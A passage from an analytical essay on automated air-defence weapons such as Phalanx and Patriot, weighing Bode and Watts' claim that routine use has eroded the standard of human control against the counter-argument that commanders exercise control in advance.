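Bode and Watts think the damage may come from weapons that hardly anyone proposes to ban. They argue that states set standards by what they do as well as by what they negotiate. Navies and armies have used automatic air defence for decades, and each new system left its operators with less to do. The 28 systems in their catalogue matter to the argument because they are ordinary. Without openly debating it, states came to accept a person watching a screen, with an abort button to press, as a form of control. Negotiators then saw no problem with these weapons because they considered them old and defensive.

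The American directive supports part of this. Phalanx had been at sea for more than 30 years when the Pentagon wrote an exemption that fits it, so the practice came before the rule. The 2023 exemption for guarding uncrewed vessels is stronger evidence, because it extends the same permission to a case where no crew is in danger.

Even if the standard for missiles has fallen, the change may not have spread to guns aimed at people. The catalogue cannot show that it has, because it records what air defence systems can do, and Bode and Watts often could not establish which mode a crew was using. Elsewhere, practice has sometimes moved towards more human control. When the US military put Phalanx on land, its crews began confirming targets that the naval gun can engage unaided. DODAAM says buyers of the Super aEgis II asked for more human control, and all of them chose it. There is still no well-documented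 case of a border gun killing somebody without a person's approval, more than 40 years after Phalanx entered service.

Defenders of automatic air defence reply that Bode and Watts look for control at the wrong stage. They argue that a commander controls the weapon before it detects anything, by choosing the area, the hours, the type of target and the firing mode, and that waiting for approval after detection would lead to deaths.

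How well advance control works depends on whether the person setting the limits knows what is likely to come within them. It works well for a ship alone in open water. It failed when *Jarrett*'s gun hit *Missouri*, although a more specific limit could have prevented that accident by requiring the crew to leave automatic mode whenever a friendly ship was within reach of the gun's rounds. A commander who does not know how the machine classifies targets also does not know exactly what they have authorised. In the Tornado case, the limits were not really the commander's, because they came from Patriot's overly broad software criteria.

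The claim that waiting for human approval endangers lives holds for very fast missiles and for salvos, which leave a Phalanx crew almost no time to approve a shot. It is weaker for rockets, since Iron Dome officers approve interceptions within seconds and the system still works. Sailors on the *Stark* died because its gun did not fire, but nobody there was waiting for permission. The claim hardly applies at a border fence, where people usually approach on foot.

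Bode and Watts would answer that such a quick approval provides almost no scrutiny. An officer often can't properly check the rocket's path that quickly, but one who knows that a helicopter has just taken off still has time to hold fire.
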